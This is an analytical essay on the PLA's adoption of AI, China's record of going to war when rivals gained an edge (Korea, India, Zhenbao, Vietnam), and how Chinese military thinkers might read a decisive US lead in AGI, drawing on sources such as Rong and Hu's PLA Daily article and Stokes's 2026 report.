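The clearest reports of AI in everyday use come from logistics. Army, navy and air force units have described using AI to run their warehouses, and PLA researchers want it to predict which parts will fail and how much fuel aircraft will need. Some have proposed humanoid robots carrying 3D printers to make spare parts on the battlefield, though researchers admit that power supply and movement remain problems. This work matters for the speed of a campaign because a force that fires its missiles faster needs resupply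 sooner.

The evidence for faster kill chains is much weaker. Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications discuss speeding up combat decisions and getting AI systems to cooperate only as concepts, with no concrete applications or published results. The televised drone test is somewhat stronger evidence, but it was a demonstration by researchers, and a combat unit might not be able to do the same while an enemy jammed its signals. Secrecy may partly explain why the evidence is weaker, since Chinese media rarely cover AI weapons and tactics in as much depth as logistics.

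Earlier CSET research, which Bresnick summarizes, found that the PLA was buying AI not only for logistics and maintenance but also for intelligence analysis, information warfare, navigation and target recognition. These purchases suggest that intelligentization is more than a slogan, but they do not show that the products work together, which the whole theory depends on.

In April 2024 the PLA created an Information Support Force to build and run its networks, and the following year it gave that force its own engineering university. In September 2025 it displayed new unmanned weapons at a parade in Beijing. A parade can prove that a weapon exists, but spectators cannot see the software and data links, which are the difficult part of intelligentized warfare.

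One brigade of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, has put AI to a more practical use by upgrading its simulated training system. Zhang Kejin and colleagues visited the brigade, where soldiers used to feel that simulated training was like playing a video game. The system now copies the movements of real troops into a virtual battlefield and gives them a computer-controlled enemy. In the exercise that the reporters watched, soldiers tried to jam an unidentified drone, but it kept coming and they had to prepare to shoot it down. The system also shows which teams reacted slowly. This should improve training, but it is much less advanced than AI that could plan a campaign.

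Combat would be the real test, and the PLA has no recent experience of it. Wang and colleagues write that even in Ukraine, after years of fighting with huge numbers of drones, soldiers still flew most of them by hand and the drones did not coordinate with one another. The PLA has studied that war closely and can copy tactics from it, but it cannot learn from it how its own software would behave under attack.

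## What China did when stronger rivals pulled ahead

The PLA's textbooks describe how China should fight, and China's record since 1949 gives some idea of when its leaders chose to. Between 1950 and 1979 China fought American, Indian, Soviet and Vietnamese forces, each time because its leaders thought a nearby threat was growing. It has also faced rivals far ahead of it in nuclear weapons, precision weapons and missile defense, but it has never attacked one to stop such a lead. Instead, it has built its own weapons, even when that took decades.

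### Four wars close to home

North Korea started the Korean War in June 1950, but China struck first in its own war with the United States. American-led forces crossed into North Korea in early October, after Beijing had warned them not to. Chinese troops entered the country later that month and attacked in great strength in November. The Chinese government called them volunteers and named the war "Resist America, Aid Korea." At a meeting on 7 July, when North Korea was still winning, the Central Military Commission had already decided to assemble an army near the border, according to *Fighting for reputation*, Sijin Cheng's 2014 dissertation on Chinese deterrence.

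Godwin and Miller argue in *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013) that Beijing wanted to save a communist ally and keep American forces away from its own border. Christensen writes in *Posing Problems without Catching Up* (2001) that Chinese leaders had also convinced themselves that war with the United States was inevitable. They hoped a single bold offensive would drive the Americans off the Korean peninsula and leave China safer for years. The PLA advanced past Seoul but no further. China then fought for another two and a half years and, by its own count, lost nearly 200,000 dead.

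It is harder to say whether China or India moved first in their border conflict. According to Indian intelligence, by late 1961 China had set up as many as 21 new posts in the disputed western Himalayas, extending its control over another 4,600 square kilometers. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, then ordered the Indian army forward, and by the summer of 1962 it had 36 new posts there, some behind Chinese positions. China launched the first large attack in October 1962.

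Fravel (2008), in *Power Shifts and Escalation*, traces that decision to a belief that only force would stop the Indian advance. China also felt weak at home because of unrest in Xinjiang and the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign. The Nationalists on Taiwan were preparing to invade. Premier Zhou Enlai complained that foreigners were exploiting China's "dire straits." Mao reportedly expected an attack to bring ten years of quiet on the border. China stopped after a month and gave up most of the land it had taken.

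In 1969 China attacked the forces of a nuclear superpower, the Soviet Union. On 2 March some 300 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, one of a group of islands in the border river that CNA describes as tiny, uninhabited and strategically meaningless. The Soviets had doubled their infantry divisions in the region over the previous few years, and their patrols had become more aggressive. Their invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 made Chinese leaders worry that China might be next. According to Stevens, China planned to teach the Soviets "a bitter lesson" while fighting only where victory was certain. A larger battle followed on 15 March. Godwin and Miller think the Soviets started it, while Stevens thinks China did. Smaller clashes continued for months, but neither side went to full-scale war.

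Vietnam signed a defense treaty with Moscow in November 1978 and invaded Cambodia, China's ally, the following month. Chinese leaders already faced Soviet armies to the north and now feared encirclement. They sent the PLA into Vietnam in February 1979, announced at once that the operation would be limited, and began withdrawing in early March, after an estimated 20,000 Chinese soldiers had died. Vietnam kept its troops in Cambodia for another ten years, but China showed that Moscow would not fight for its new ally, which may have been the more important aim.

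Beijing called the last three of these "self-defense" actions. In all four, China launched the first large attack on that opponent, though it usually gave warning. Godwin and Miller find that China publicly threatened force before Korea, India and Vietnam, through escalating protests, newspaper commentaries and leaders' statements. They treat only Zhenbao as a possible exception. The warnings did not rule out surprise, and American commanders in Korea still misjudged how hard China would strike.

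### Fighting before things get worse

A common explanation for these wars is that China fights when it expects its position to deteriorate. In political science, a window of vulnerability opens when an enemy will soon be able to do a state more harm, and a window of opportunity closes when a state will soon lose the chance to get what it wants. In either case, the trend matters more than the present balance, so a weak state may attack a strong one if it expects to be even weaker next year. Christensen's 2006 chapter *Windows and War* applies this idea to China's use of force. *What Will Drive China to War?*, an essay that draws on Christensen, reports that most scholars of the subject similarly conclude that China attacks when it "worries its enemies are closing in."

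Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government thinks it has a 30 percent chance of keeping a border province if it fights now, and a 10 percent chance if it has to fight in five years. If war is certain, it should fight now. But if war may never come, the government keeps the province for as long as peace lasts. Ignoring the other harms of war, it should wait unless it thinks the chance of a later war is above about 78 percent. A worsening trend alone is therefore not enough reason to fight now. Leaders also have to be nearly sure that war is coming, as China's were in 1950.

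Fravel tested a narrower version of the idea on China's 23 territorial disputes between 1949 and 2005. China used force in only six of them and offered concessions in 17. He measures a state's position in a dispute by how much of the contested land it holds and how well its forces can operate there. China mostly fought when an opponent was gaining on one of these measures, and mostly left weak neighbors alone. In July 1954, for example, Mao told colleagues that they had to stop Washington from signing a defense treaty with Taiwan. The PLA began shelling the Nationalist-held island of Jinmen in September. The attack helped bring about the treaty, which was signed in December.

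Some crises passed without fighting because the trend against China reversed. In June 1962, as the Nationalists mobilized, China moved five divisions to the coast opposite Taiwan. An American ambassador then told his Chinese counterpart in Warsaw that Washington would not support a Nationalist invasion, and China did not attack. Fravel sees a similar pattern in 1999 and 2002, when American officials publicly distanced themselves from statements by Taiwan's presidents that sounded like steps toward independence.

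Fravel and Christensen disagree in a way that matters a great deal for AI. Fravel says Christensen's argument concerns China's overall position in the world, while his own concerns its position in a particular dispute. A rival's general technological lead could be a reason for war if Christensen is right, but on Fravel's version the lead would have to threaten China's hold on, or hopes for, a particular territory, which in practice probably means Taiwan. Fravel has tested his version more systematically, but he leaves out the 1979 war because China was not fighting over land. He also concedes that his theory does not explain China's attacks on Vietnamese hilltops in the 1980s, which had more to do with its rivalry with Moscow. The broader fear of encirclement seems to explain both conflicts better.

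Stevens puts more weight on opportunity. He attributes China's seizure of the western Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in January 1974 to South Vietnam's impending collapse and the American withdrawal. Fravel points out that South Vietnam and the Philippines had been occupying islands and searching for oil nearby, so China's claims were getting weaker. Both can be right, since China's weakening claims gave it a motive to act and South Vietnam's weakness gave it the opportunity. China had also lost ground in the Paracels in 1959, but its navy was too weak to respond then.

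### Deterrence, reputation and politics at home

Other scholars emphasize different motives. In Allen Whiting's classic account, summarized by Sijin Cheng, China fought to protect its territory after its warnings had failed, and was most alarmed when foreign pressure coincided with trouble at home. Godwin and Miller broadly agree, and they also describe a case in which Chinese deterrence succeeded. From 1965 China openly sent antiaircraft gunners and engineers into North Vietnam, and the United States never invaded the North. Memories of Korea were certainly one reason for Washington's restraint, though it had others.

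Sijin Cheng thinks Chinese leaders also fought to protect their reputation in 1950, 1962 and 1969, because they believed backing down once would invite another challenge. Fravel objects that a government so concerned with looking tough over land would not have made so many territorial concessions in the early 1960s. His objection is good for small border disputes but weaker for confrontations with a superpower, where leaders may have cared more about how they looked.

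Domestic politics mattered too. The historian Chen Jian argues that Mao wanted a revolutionary struggle abroad to help transform society at home. Chen dates the decision to enter Korea to August 1950, before the American landing at Inchon turned the war around. If he is right, the American advance toward China's border cannot have been the whole cause. In 1958 Mao shelled Jinmen again, partly to rally the country behind the Great Leap Forward. Fravel accepts that this explains the August timing but notes that the air force had been preparing since January, after several years of growing American support for Taiwan.

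All of these accounts fit the war with India, so that war isn't evidence for one over another. The sources are also a problem, because much of what scholars know about Mao's reasoning comes from official histories and the memoirs of Chinese officers, who had strong reasons to present each war as one that China had to fight. Even so, in all four wars China's leaders feared what would happen if they waited, and each time the fear was about foreign armies or hostile alliances near China's borders.

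### Living under the American bomb

The closest precedent for a decisive AI lead is probably American nuclear superiority in the 1950s. The United States had several hundred atomic bombs when it fought China in Korea, and China had none. In 1955 the United States threatened to use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan, and in 1957 China learned that the United States planned to base nuclear-armed missiles on the island.

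Mao and his colleagues decided to build a nuclear bomb in January 1955, during the crisis over the islands near Taiwan. They began with Soviet help, which Moscow later withdrew. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, but it had no missile that could reach most of the American mainland until about 1981. For some three decades, then, its leaders could not answer an American nuclear attack with a comparable one. According to the political scientist Avery Goldstein, whose work Sijin Cheng discusses, Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons for much the same reason as China. All three were middle-sized powers that doubted a superpower ally would protect them.

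China still used force under this threat, shelling Jinmen in 1954 and 1958, but it kept the fighting within limits. Godwin and Miller note that in 1958 Chinese gunners fired on Taiwan's supply ships but not on their American escorts, and the Americans did not fire on Chinese targets either.

This history is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because China had no aircraft or missiles that could reach an American weapons laboratory. For much of the 1950s, it could also hope that its Soviet ally would deter an American attack. Nobody knows what Mao would have done if he had been able to destroy the American nuclear program.

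### When China was the target

In the 1960s both superpowers considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear program. The Kennedy administration approached the Soviets in 1963 about ways to stop China from getting the bomb, but they were not interested. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike in September 1964, a month before the first Chinese test.

The Soviet threat was more serious. After the fighting on Zhenbao in 1969, Moscow moved a bomber squadron from Eastern Europe to Central Asia, where its exercises looked like practice for an attack on the nuclear plant at Lanzhou, according to Godwin and Miller. The plant enriched uranium for Chinese bombs. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch in Washington how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. The Soviets may have wanted an answer,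 or they may have expected the story to reach Beijing and frighten its leaders into talks.

Zhou met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing's airport in September, and they agreed to reopen border negotiations. China's leaders still feared a surprise attack, so in October they put the armed forces on alert, and many of the leaders left the capital. They also continued testing nuclear weapons and moved toward better relations with Washington, which led to President Nixon's visit in 1972. Although China faced a possible preventive attack, it did not try to destroy the Soviet bombers first, which would have been close to suicidal against a much stronger neighbor.

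Fravel notes that Soviet patrols became less assertive after the Zhenbao ambush, as Beijing had wanted, but the ambush also provoked the nuclear threat, and Moscow kept sending more divisions. Chinese leaders evidently did not foresee how far a small, deliberate fight might escalate.

No one has established why Moscow held back. It may have feared American disapproval, a long war with the world's most populous country, or a Chinese bomb surviving the attack. A state that attacks a rival's strategic program can rarely be sure of destroying all of it.

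### Weapons the stronger side would fear

Stevens writes that after the 1991 Gulf War, the PLA looked for *shashoujian*, or "trump card" weapons, such as sea mines, that could offset American strengths cheaply. The 2000 edition of *Science of Campaigns*, which Christensen quotes, says that a large technological gap will last "long into the future." It tells officers to study how "the inferior" can defeat "the superior" with the weapons they have.

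The aim was to hurt the United States enough to keep it out of a war over Taiwan. Some Chinese officials and analysts told Christensen that a few American casualties would be enough, while others thought it might take as many as 10,000. They often cited Somalia, which American troops left after losing 18 men in one battle in 1993. Many also read NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo as proof that Americans would fight only from a safe distance. The United States has since fought in Afghanistan for twenty years, which ought to have weakened this belief.

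After the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, one government analyst told Christensen that ordinary Chinese had begun calling Party leaders "traitors" for being too soft on foreigners. Beijing protested diplomatically, but its lasting response was to speed up work on trump-card weapons in a secret program. Foreign analysts call it Project 995, after the month of the bombing, May 1999.

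The political scientist Fiona Cunningham argues in *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025) that the weapons that followed were substitutes for nuclear threats. A country that expects to lose a conventional war can try to frighten its enemy by threatening to use nuclear weapons first, as Pakistan does with India. China had ruled that out with its no-first-use pledge and could not yet count on beating American forces, so it turned to accurate conventional missiles, cyberattacks and weapons that can destroy satellites. China can threaten to shut down an enemy's power grid or blind its satellites without breaking the pledge, and such a threat may make the enemy fear a wider war. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, and by the following year the Pentagon counted about a thousand short-range missiles opposite Taiwan.

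Cunningham's argument accounts well for the kinds of weapons China built in the 1990s and 2000s, but less well for its nuclear buildup in the 2020s. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and about 600 in 2024, which suggests Chinese leaders no longer thought the substitutes were enough.

American missile defenses may be part of the reason China expanded and improved its missile force. The United States left the treaty limiting such defenses in 2002, and Chinese strategists worried that an American first strike could destroy most of their missiles and that defenses could then stop the few that survived. China put more missiles on trucks and submarines, fitted several warheads to some of its older missiles, and developed gliders that can maneuver on the way to their targets. When South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defense battery whose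 radar might see into China, Beijing punished South Korean businesses and stopped group tours. It did not attack the battery, though its missiles could easily reach it. This is better evidence of restraint than China's conduct in the 1950s, because this time China had the means to strike.

### How an AI lead might differ

China did not attack the source of any of the four leads considered here: American nuclear weapons, Soviet nuclear weapons, precision weapons and missile defense. But four cases are too few to rule out a substantial risk. If each lead had carried a one-in-four chance of provoking such an attack, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance of seeing none. The cases are also not independent, since the same Party ruled throughout and learned from each one.

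China now has weapons it lacked in the 1950s. The missiles and cyber forces it built to cope with American superiority could also damage the computers and power supplies that an American AI program relies on. The American nuclear arsenal would still be a very strong reason not to attack them.

In the past, China could also protect itself from stronger rivals without fully catching up. A country doesn't need as many nuclear weapons as its rival to be fairly safe from attack, because even a few surviving missiles can destroy cities. That is largely why China could tolerate American superiority for so long. An AI lead would be harder to tolerate if it let the United States find every Chinese submarine and mobile missile, or intercept whatever survived a first strike. If AI also sped up AI research, the gap might widen every month while China tried to catch up.

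On the other hand, an AI lead might be much easier for China to tolerate than an army at its border. Chinese leaders could see American troops approaching the Yalu and count Soviet divisions in Mongolia, but they might not know how far ahead an American laboratory was, or for how long. They could hope to copy its methods or steal its models. As long as they thought they could catch up, they would have a strong reason to wait, and China's record suggests that they probably would.

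Taiwan is the most likely link between a US lead in AI and China's earlier wars. If American AI made a future invasion look hopeless, Chinese leaders who had been willing to wait for unification might conclude that their last chance was disappearing. They would then face the kind of worsening territorial dispute that has often led China to use force, and the AI lead would matter mainly through its effect on that dispute.

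## How the PLA would probably read a decisive US lead in AI

PLA authors have written a lot about AI in battle, but very little about what would happen if the United States reached AGI well before China. The main exception is a January 2025 newspaper article. Any account of how the PLA would read such a lead has to rely on that article, a dispute over how seriously Chinese leaders take AGI, and Chinese reactions to American statements, so much of it is inference.

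### The gap in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. It finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

The US lead in AI seems to have narrowed and then begun to widen again during 2026. In May, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had run about four months behind the best closed ones since January. Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. In September, the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing the gap. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. He cited export controls on chips and a crackdown on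 distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one.

Percentages make the gap look smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent and called that the lowest on record. The two figures must use different measures or rounding, because otherwise 3 percent would not be a record low. A gap of a few points can hide a real difference, since a model that answers 90 percent of a test correctly makes over 40 percent more mistakes than one that answers 93 percent correctly.

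The gap in computing power is much wider. Lin Junyang, who led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, acknowledged in January 2026 that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much as Chinese ones. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Export controls have added to China's shortage, as *Sharper* (2026), a digest from the Center for a New American Security, points out. But President Trump has since allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. Center for China Analysis' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference in July, finds that the shortage does constrain Chinese labs, but that they have real ways around it.

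Some of those ways depend on the United States. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China can do with its own chips, data and talent from what it gets through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage, to assess whether China would catch up if American labs slowed down. The distinction should also worry Beijing, because Washington may be able to cut off some of the distillation, smuggling and espionage, which would leave China further behind than the published lag suggests.

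A lead of four to nine months is not decisive, since China has usually matched the advances it sees within a year. But the same lead could become decisive if AI progress sped up. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months. A country seven months behind can then complete tasks half as long as the leader's. If AI starts to speed up AI research and the doubling time falls to two months, a country seven months behind can complete tasks only about one-eleventh as long.

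### What *PLA Daily* published about AGI

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, filled a full page of *PLA Daily* on 21 January 2025. Both belonged to the College of Joint Operations at the PLA's National Defense University. Hu was a professor who had held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system as its chief designer. Xi had signed the order awarding him a military merit citation. By 2020, his audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform.

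Hu's standing makes the article worth reading closely, but it is a signed newspaper essay in which two well-read officers seem to be exploring ideas. It consists largely of questions and cites Plato, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton as authorities. It also credits Cornell University with a war-gaming study that researchers elsewhere carried out, a mistake that appeared in press coverage of the study.

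Rong and Hu disagree with the "many" who think AGI would only improve existing weapons. They think it would speed up science itself and might leave a weaker side no chance to act. Some scholars hope AGI will end war, because wars often begin when governments misjudge each other's strength, and AGI could reduce such mistakes. Rong and Hu answer that it might also make leaders overconfident and tempt them to gamble. They add that because AGI would favor the attacker, "the optimal defensive strategy becomes striking first."

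In the article, that clause is part of an explanation of why war would not disappear, though it sounds like advice when read alone. In the same sentence, Rong and Hu go on to warn of a broken balance between offense and defense, new security dilemmas and a greater risk of war. A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make its rivals feel less safe, so that they arm or act in turn. Rong and Hu describe the incentive to strike first as a danger that would affect every state with AGI weapons. They do not recommend that China act on it, and they name no target or moment for an attack. The passage opens with what "some scholars argue," so it is unclear how much of it is their own view.

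At the end of the article, Rong and Hu write that learning to work with AGI and learning "how to guard against an adversary's AGI surprise strike" should be among the PLA's first concerns for the coming period. The Chinese word for the strike, *tuxi*, means a sudden military attack, not a technical breakthrough. Rong and Hu do not explain what guarding against it would involve. It could mean better early warning, or backup command posts and networks that can work when damaged. A reader who believed the earlier passage might take it to mean striking first, but Rong and Hu do not make that connection.

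Elsewhere they favor restraint. They want AI to stay under human control and "aligned" with human values, and they warn that a lack of experience with AGI makes it easy to overestimate an opponent. In an afterword, the editor Ye Chaoyang adds that people tend to expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run.

No visible follow-up appeared. In 2025 and 2026 the PLA's public discussion of AI turned to practical matters such as buying systems and using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Wang and colleagues at RAND found little about escalation in the PLA-linked journal articles they read, which were published from January 2024 to July 2025. Other officers may not have been interested in the subject, or the discussion may have continued in secret. Either way, the article shows that the PLA allowed senior scholars to raise the danger of an AGI attack in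 its main newspaper, but not that the PLA reached a conclusion about it.

### Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

A government that thinks AGI is decades away, or a marketing term, will not be alarmed to hear that a rival is close to it. Most specialists doubt that China's leaders have made AGI a priority. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI as a powerful tool and that AGI is not their goal (Chan 2026). He has also pointed out that official documents rarely mention AGI and that Xi did not use the term at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. The government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 sets targets for AI adoption of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but none for reaching AGI.

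The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh came to a similar view in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He found little evidence of a top-down Chinese AGI effort and argued that talk of a race served the interests of Western companies. He acknowledged that he could not see into China's defense sector, which is a large gap when the question is about the PLA.

Matthew Johnson took the opposite view in an October 2025 Jamestown Foundation article, arguing that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy. Much of his evidence was that official documents use the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that can translate a letter and write code. Many of the documents Johnson cited make more sense with the second meaning. Rong and Hu avoided this ambiguity by spelling out the Chinese term once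 and then using the English letters "AGI."

The ambiguity may mislead Chinese readers too. An article on the Hong Kong-based site China-US Focus describes American policy since the Obama administration as a strategy of technological leadership in "the AGI domain." It counts Trump's 2019 executive order as part of that strategy, though the order's title refers only to artificial intelligence. Someone who reads American documents this way could conclude that Washington has been racing for AGI for a decade.

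Chinese companies are much less ambiguous about AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's goal is AGI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Zhang Peng, who heads the AI company Z.ai, describing a machine brain that acts on the world, observes the results and changes itself. Some local governments are also interested. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* describes projects in that city that expose AI to real-world problems as a route toward general AI.

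ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic. ChinaTalk finds the Skeptic more convincing on government policy, because China has no central AGI project and its senior officials have shown no clear sign of expecting AGI soon. But the Believer can point to the rise of DeepSeek, which drew more official attention to AGI. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, considers four interpretations of the evidence and concludes that China's approach is a messy mix of all four. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

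Stokes's view fits the evidence best, but a government can fear a weapon it isn't trying to build. If American AGI began to threaten China's missiles or networks, the PLA would have to respond regardless of the "AI+" plan.

### A disarming capability

The most dangerous reading is that American AI is about to make a successful surprise attack possible. Rong and Hu express this fear in their closing lines. Chase and Marcellino (2025), in the RAND paper *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation*, consider a similar danger plausible, writing that AGI could yield "wonder weapons" able to overwhelm an opponent's intelligence systems and cyber defenses.

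China's nuclear force makes this fear easy to understand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has 100 mobile missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 90 of them. Missile defenses would stop half of the remaining ten, and five would reach American cities, which ought to deter any president. If AI helped American forces destroy 99, only one would survive, and it would have an even chance of getting through. A fairly small improvement in finding missiles could therefore take away most of China's ability to retaliate. Chinese leaders would be alarmed if they merely doubted that their missiles would survive, even without proof that the United States had achieved this.

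There is little public evidence that the PLA holds this view of AGI in particular. The Chinese government's November 2025 white paper on arms control gave more space than before to military AI and to early warning and rapid response for China's nuclear forces, according to Morris, Gao and Cheng in *PLA Watch*, a newsletter on the Chinese military. Early warning and rapid response would help against an AI-assisted attack, but China also has good reasons to want them against ordinary missiles.

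### A generational gap in weapons

The PLA could instead see an American lead as a repeat of 1991, when it learned from the Gulf War that its equipment was suited to an earlier kind of war. Its theory of modernization has stages that run from mechanization to intelligentization. By that theory, a rival with AGI would have completed the last stage while the PLA was still entering it.

PLA publications support this reading the most. Nearly all the officers who write about AI discuss it as a matter of modernization, and the newspaper columnist who feared falling "half a beat" behind wanted better training and new habits. The reading also suits the PLA as an organization, because generals who believe in a generational gap can ask for money and laboratories. If they announced that the enemy could now disarm China, they would have to explain how their service let that happen.

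A generational gap in weapons is less urgent than a disarming capability, because weapons take years to build and the other side can watch them being built. The gap becomes urgent over Taiwan, because the Trump administration's National Security Strategy of late 2025 makes deterring a war there a priority, "ideally by preserving military overmatch." If AI looked likely to make that advantage permanent, PLA planners might stop assuming they could close the gap in time.

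### A bid for political dominance

Chinese commentators often describe AI as a means for the United States to rule over other countries. Victor Gao, a commentator and vice president of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said at a conference in Malaysia in September 2026 that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Gao does not speak for the PLA or the government, and he did not threaten an attack. He expected open-source Chinese AI to weaken American dominance, and he expected China's control of rare earths, the metals that many weapons need, to limit what Washington could do with its lead.

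Commentary in *PLA Daily* has been similarly suspicious on other subjects. When the US National Security Strategy appeared to promise less American interference around the world, a commentator there compared the change to drawing in the fingers to make a fist. Morris and colleagues note that the commentator avoided the passages on Taiwan and the South China Sea and focused on hegemony disguised as restraint. Officers who distrust a promise to interfere less would probably give little weight to an American promise to use AGI kindly.

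A US lead in AI could also create political danger inside China. Stokes lists control of the global information environment among the ways AGI could change the balance of power. Rong and Hu worry about machines that form close relationships with people and change what they believe. The Party treats its hold on power as the first of its core interests, so it might feel more threatened by American AI that could persuade Chinese citizens than by American AI that could sink Chinese ships.

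Americans read Chinese statements the same way. In a July 2026 speech at the Shanghai conference, Xi promoted open-source AI and AI as a public good. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a Washington analysis of cyber strategy, describes a speech by Xi that month as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race.

### An overstated promise

PLA leaders could also conclude that the American achievement is impressive but matters less than the Americans think. Rong and Hu argue against this view but describe it as common. They compare it to the disappointment over cyber weapons, which many countries once expected to transform war. China's policy of spreading useful AI through factories and offices fits this view, because a government that expected AGI to be decisive would be unlikely to focus on adoption.

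There are serious reasons to doubt that a US lead in AI would be decisive. Stokes points out that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth or military power at a reasonable cost compared with the alternatives, and that this might sometimes prove unworkable. Even if a model designed a better missile, the state would still need a factory to build it. China makes more drones and ships than the United States does, and its leaders may think this matters more than a lead in software.

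This is probably close to what Beijing assumes today, while the PLA worries about falling a generation behind in technology and assumes the United States seeks dominance. Fear of a disarming attack seems to be a lesser concern for now. These views can coexist because the Party's economic planners and the officers who guard its missiles have different responsibilities.

### What could change the reading

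Visible military use of AI would probably do the most to change how the PLA views a US lead, whereas a better score on a mathematics test means little to an air defense commander. If American forces used AI to find mobile missile launchers in a war elsewhere, or to disable a country's air defense network in minutes, PLA analysts would study the operation as closely as they studied the Gulf War. A few such demonstrations could move the PLA from planning to catch up toward fearing for its deterrent.

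American statements about AI also matter, though less. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In July 2025, the Trump administration titled its AI strategy *Winning the Race* and called for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article from the US Marine Corps University Press, asks for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" so that the "Free World" can win the AGI race. In a talk titled *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, an American speaker warned that thousands of drones could kill a government's leaders overnight. A Chinese officer looking for evidence of American intentions might overlook that only the administration's strategy is government policy, and that the speaker was warning about drone strikes, not proposing them.

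The commission's proposal came two months before Rong and Hu's article, though nothing in the article shows that the proposal prompted it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how senior Biden officials came to worry about AGI after ChatGPT's release in 2022. By then the administration had already imposed broad chip controls on China. Beijing could easily see this as a settled plan to gain a lead and then keep China from catching up.

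Stokes's report, published on 27 August 2026, recommends that Washington rehearse how it might keep China from building AGI and when it would act. He wants it to consider options such as espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI system, including preventive strikes before the system exists. At an online event a week later, he urged the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes his view that a state behind in AGI could try to sabotage the leader's systems and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation."

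The Chinese news site Guancha ran the story on 4 September and called the idea reckless in its headline. A Chinese military news channel carried the story the same day. Guancha wrote that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but that open discussion of such strikes poisons the atmosphere. It quoted William Hartung, an American critic of the proposal, but left out Stokes's recommendation that Washington open diplomatic channels with China on AI.

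Stokes wrote about what to do if China got ahead, so his report is poor evidence of how the United States would use a lead of its own. Chinese readers can still see from it that a mainstream Washington think tank considers AGI important enough to risk a war between nuclear powers. A PLA strategist could also reverse the roles and ask what China should do if it fell behind.

Belief in a large first-mover advantage can make people more willing to take risks. In RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever reached it first wanted the US government to respond more aggressively, even if it had to bypass its usual procedures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that a race driven by this belief is itself dangerous, and that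 states should make their AI industries harder to knock out. The exercises tested how people would advise Washington, but the same reasoning would appeal to an adviser in Beijing.

Some developments favor cooperation. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Chase and Marcellino argue that AGI gives both countries reasons to cooperate as well as compete, because neither wants a war by mistake and neither can control rogue users or runaway systems alone. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center at a leading Beijing university, makes a similar argument but grants that no major power wants to fall behind. Talks would not remove the fear of a disarming strike, but they might give Chinese leaders another way to find out what an alarming American announcement meant.

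### Recognizing a lead in time

The PLA might not know that the United States had a decisive lead until it was too late to respond. Stokes warns that AGI may not arrive as a single event, and that outsiders may not be able to observe it. The speaker in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* points out that a nuclear program needs enrichment plants and leaves radioactive traces, while AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of facilities around the world already have. Counting data centers by satellite would not show how capable the AI systems inside them are.

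Published models give an imperfect picture of the US lead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that labs release models only every few weeks or months and that two models rarely have the same score, so the estimated gap depends on which pair an analyst compares. Chinese engineers know the public American models very well because they use them and sometimes distill them, but they know much less about models that American labs keep for their own research. If a lab used such a model to build a better one, the US lead could grow for months while the gap between public models hardly changed.

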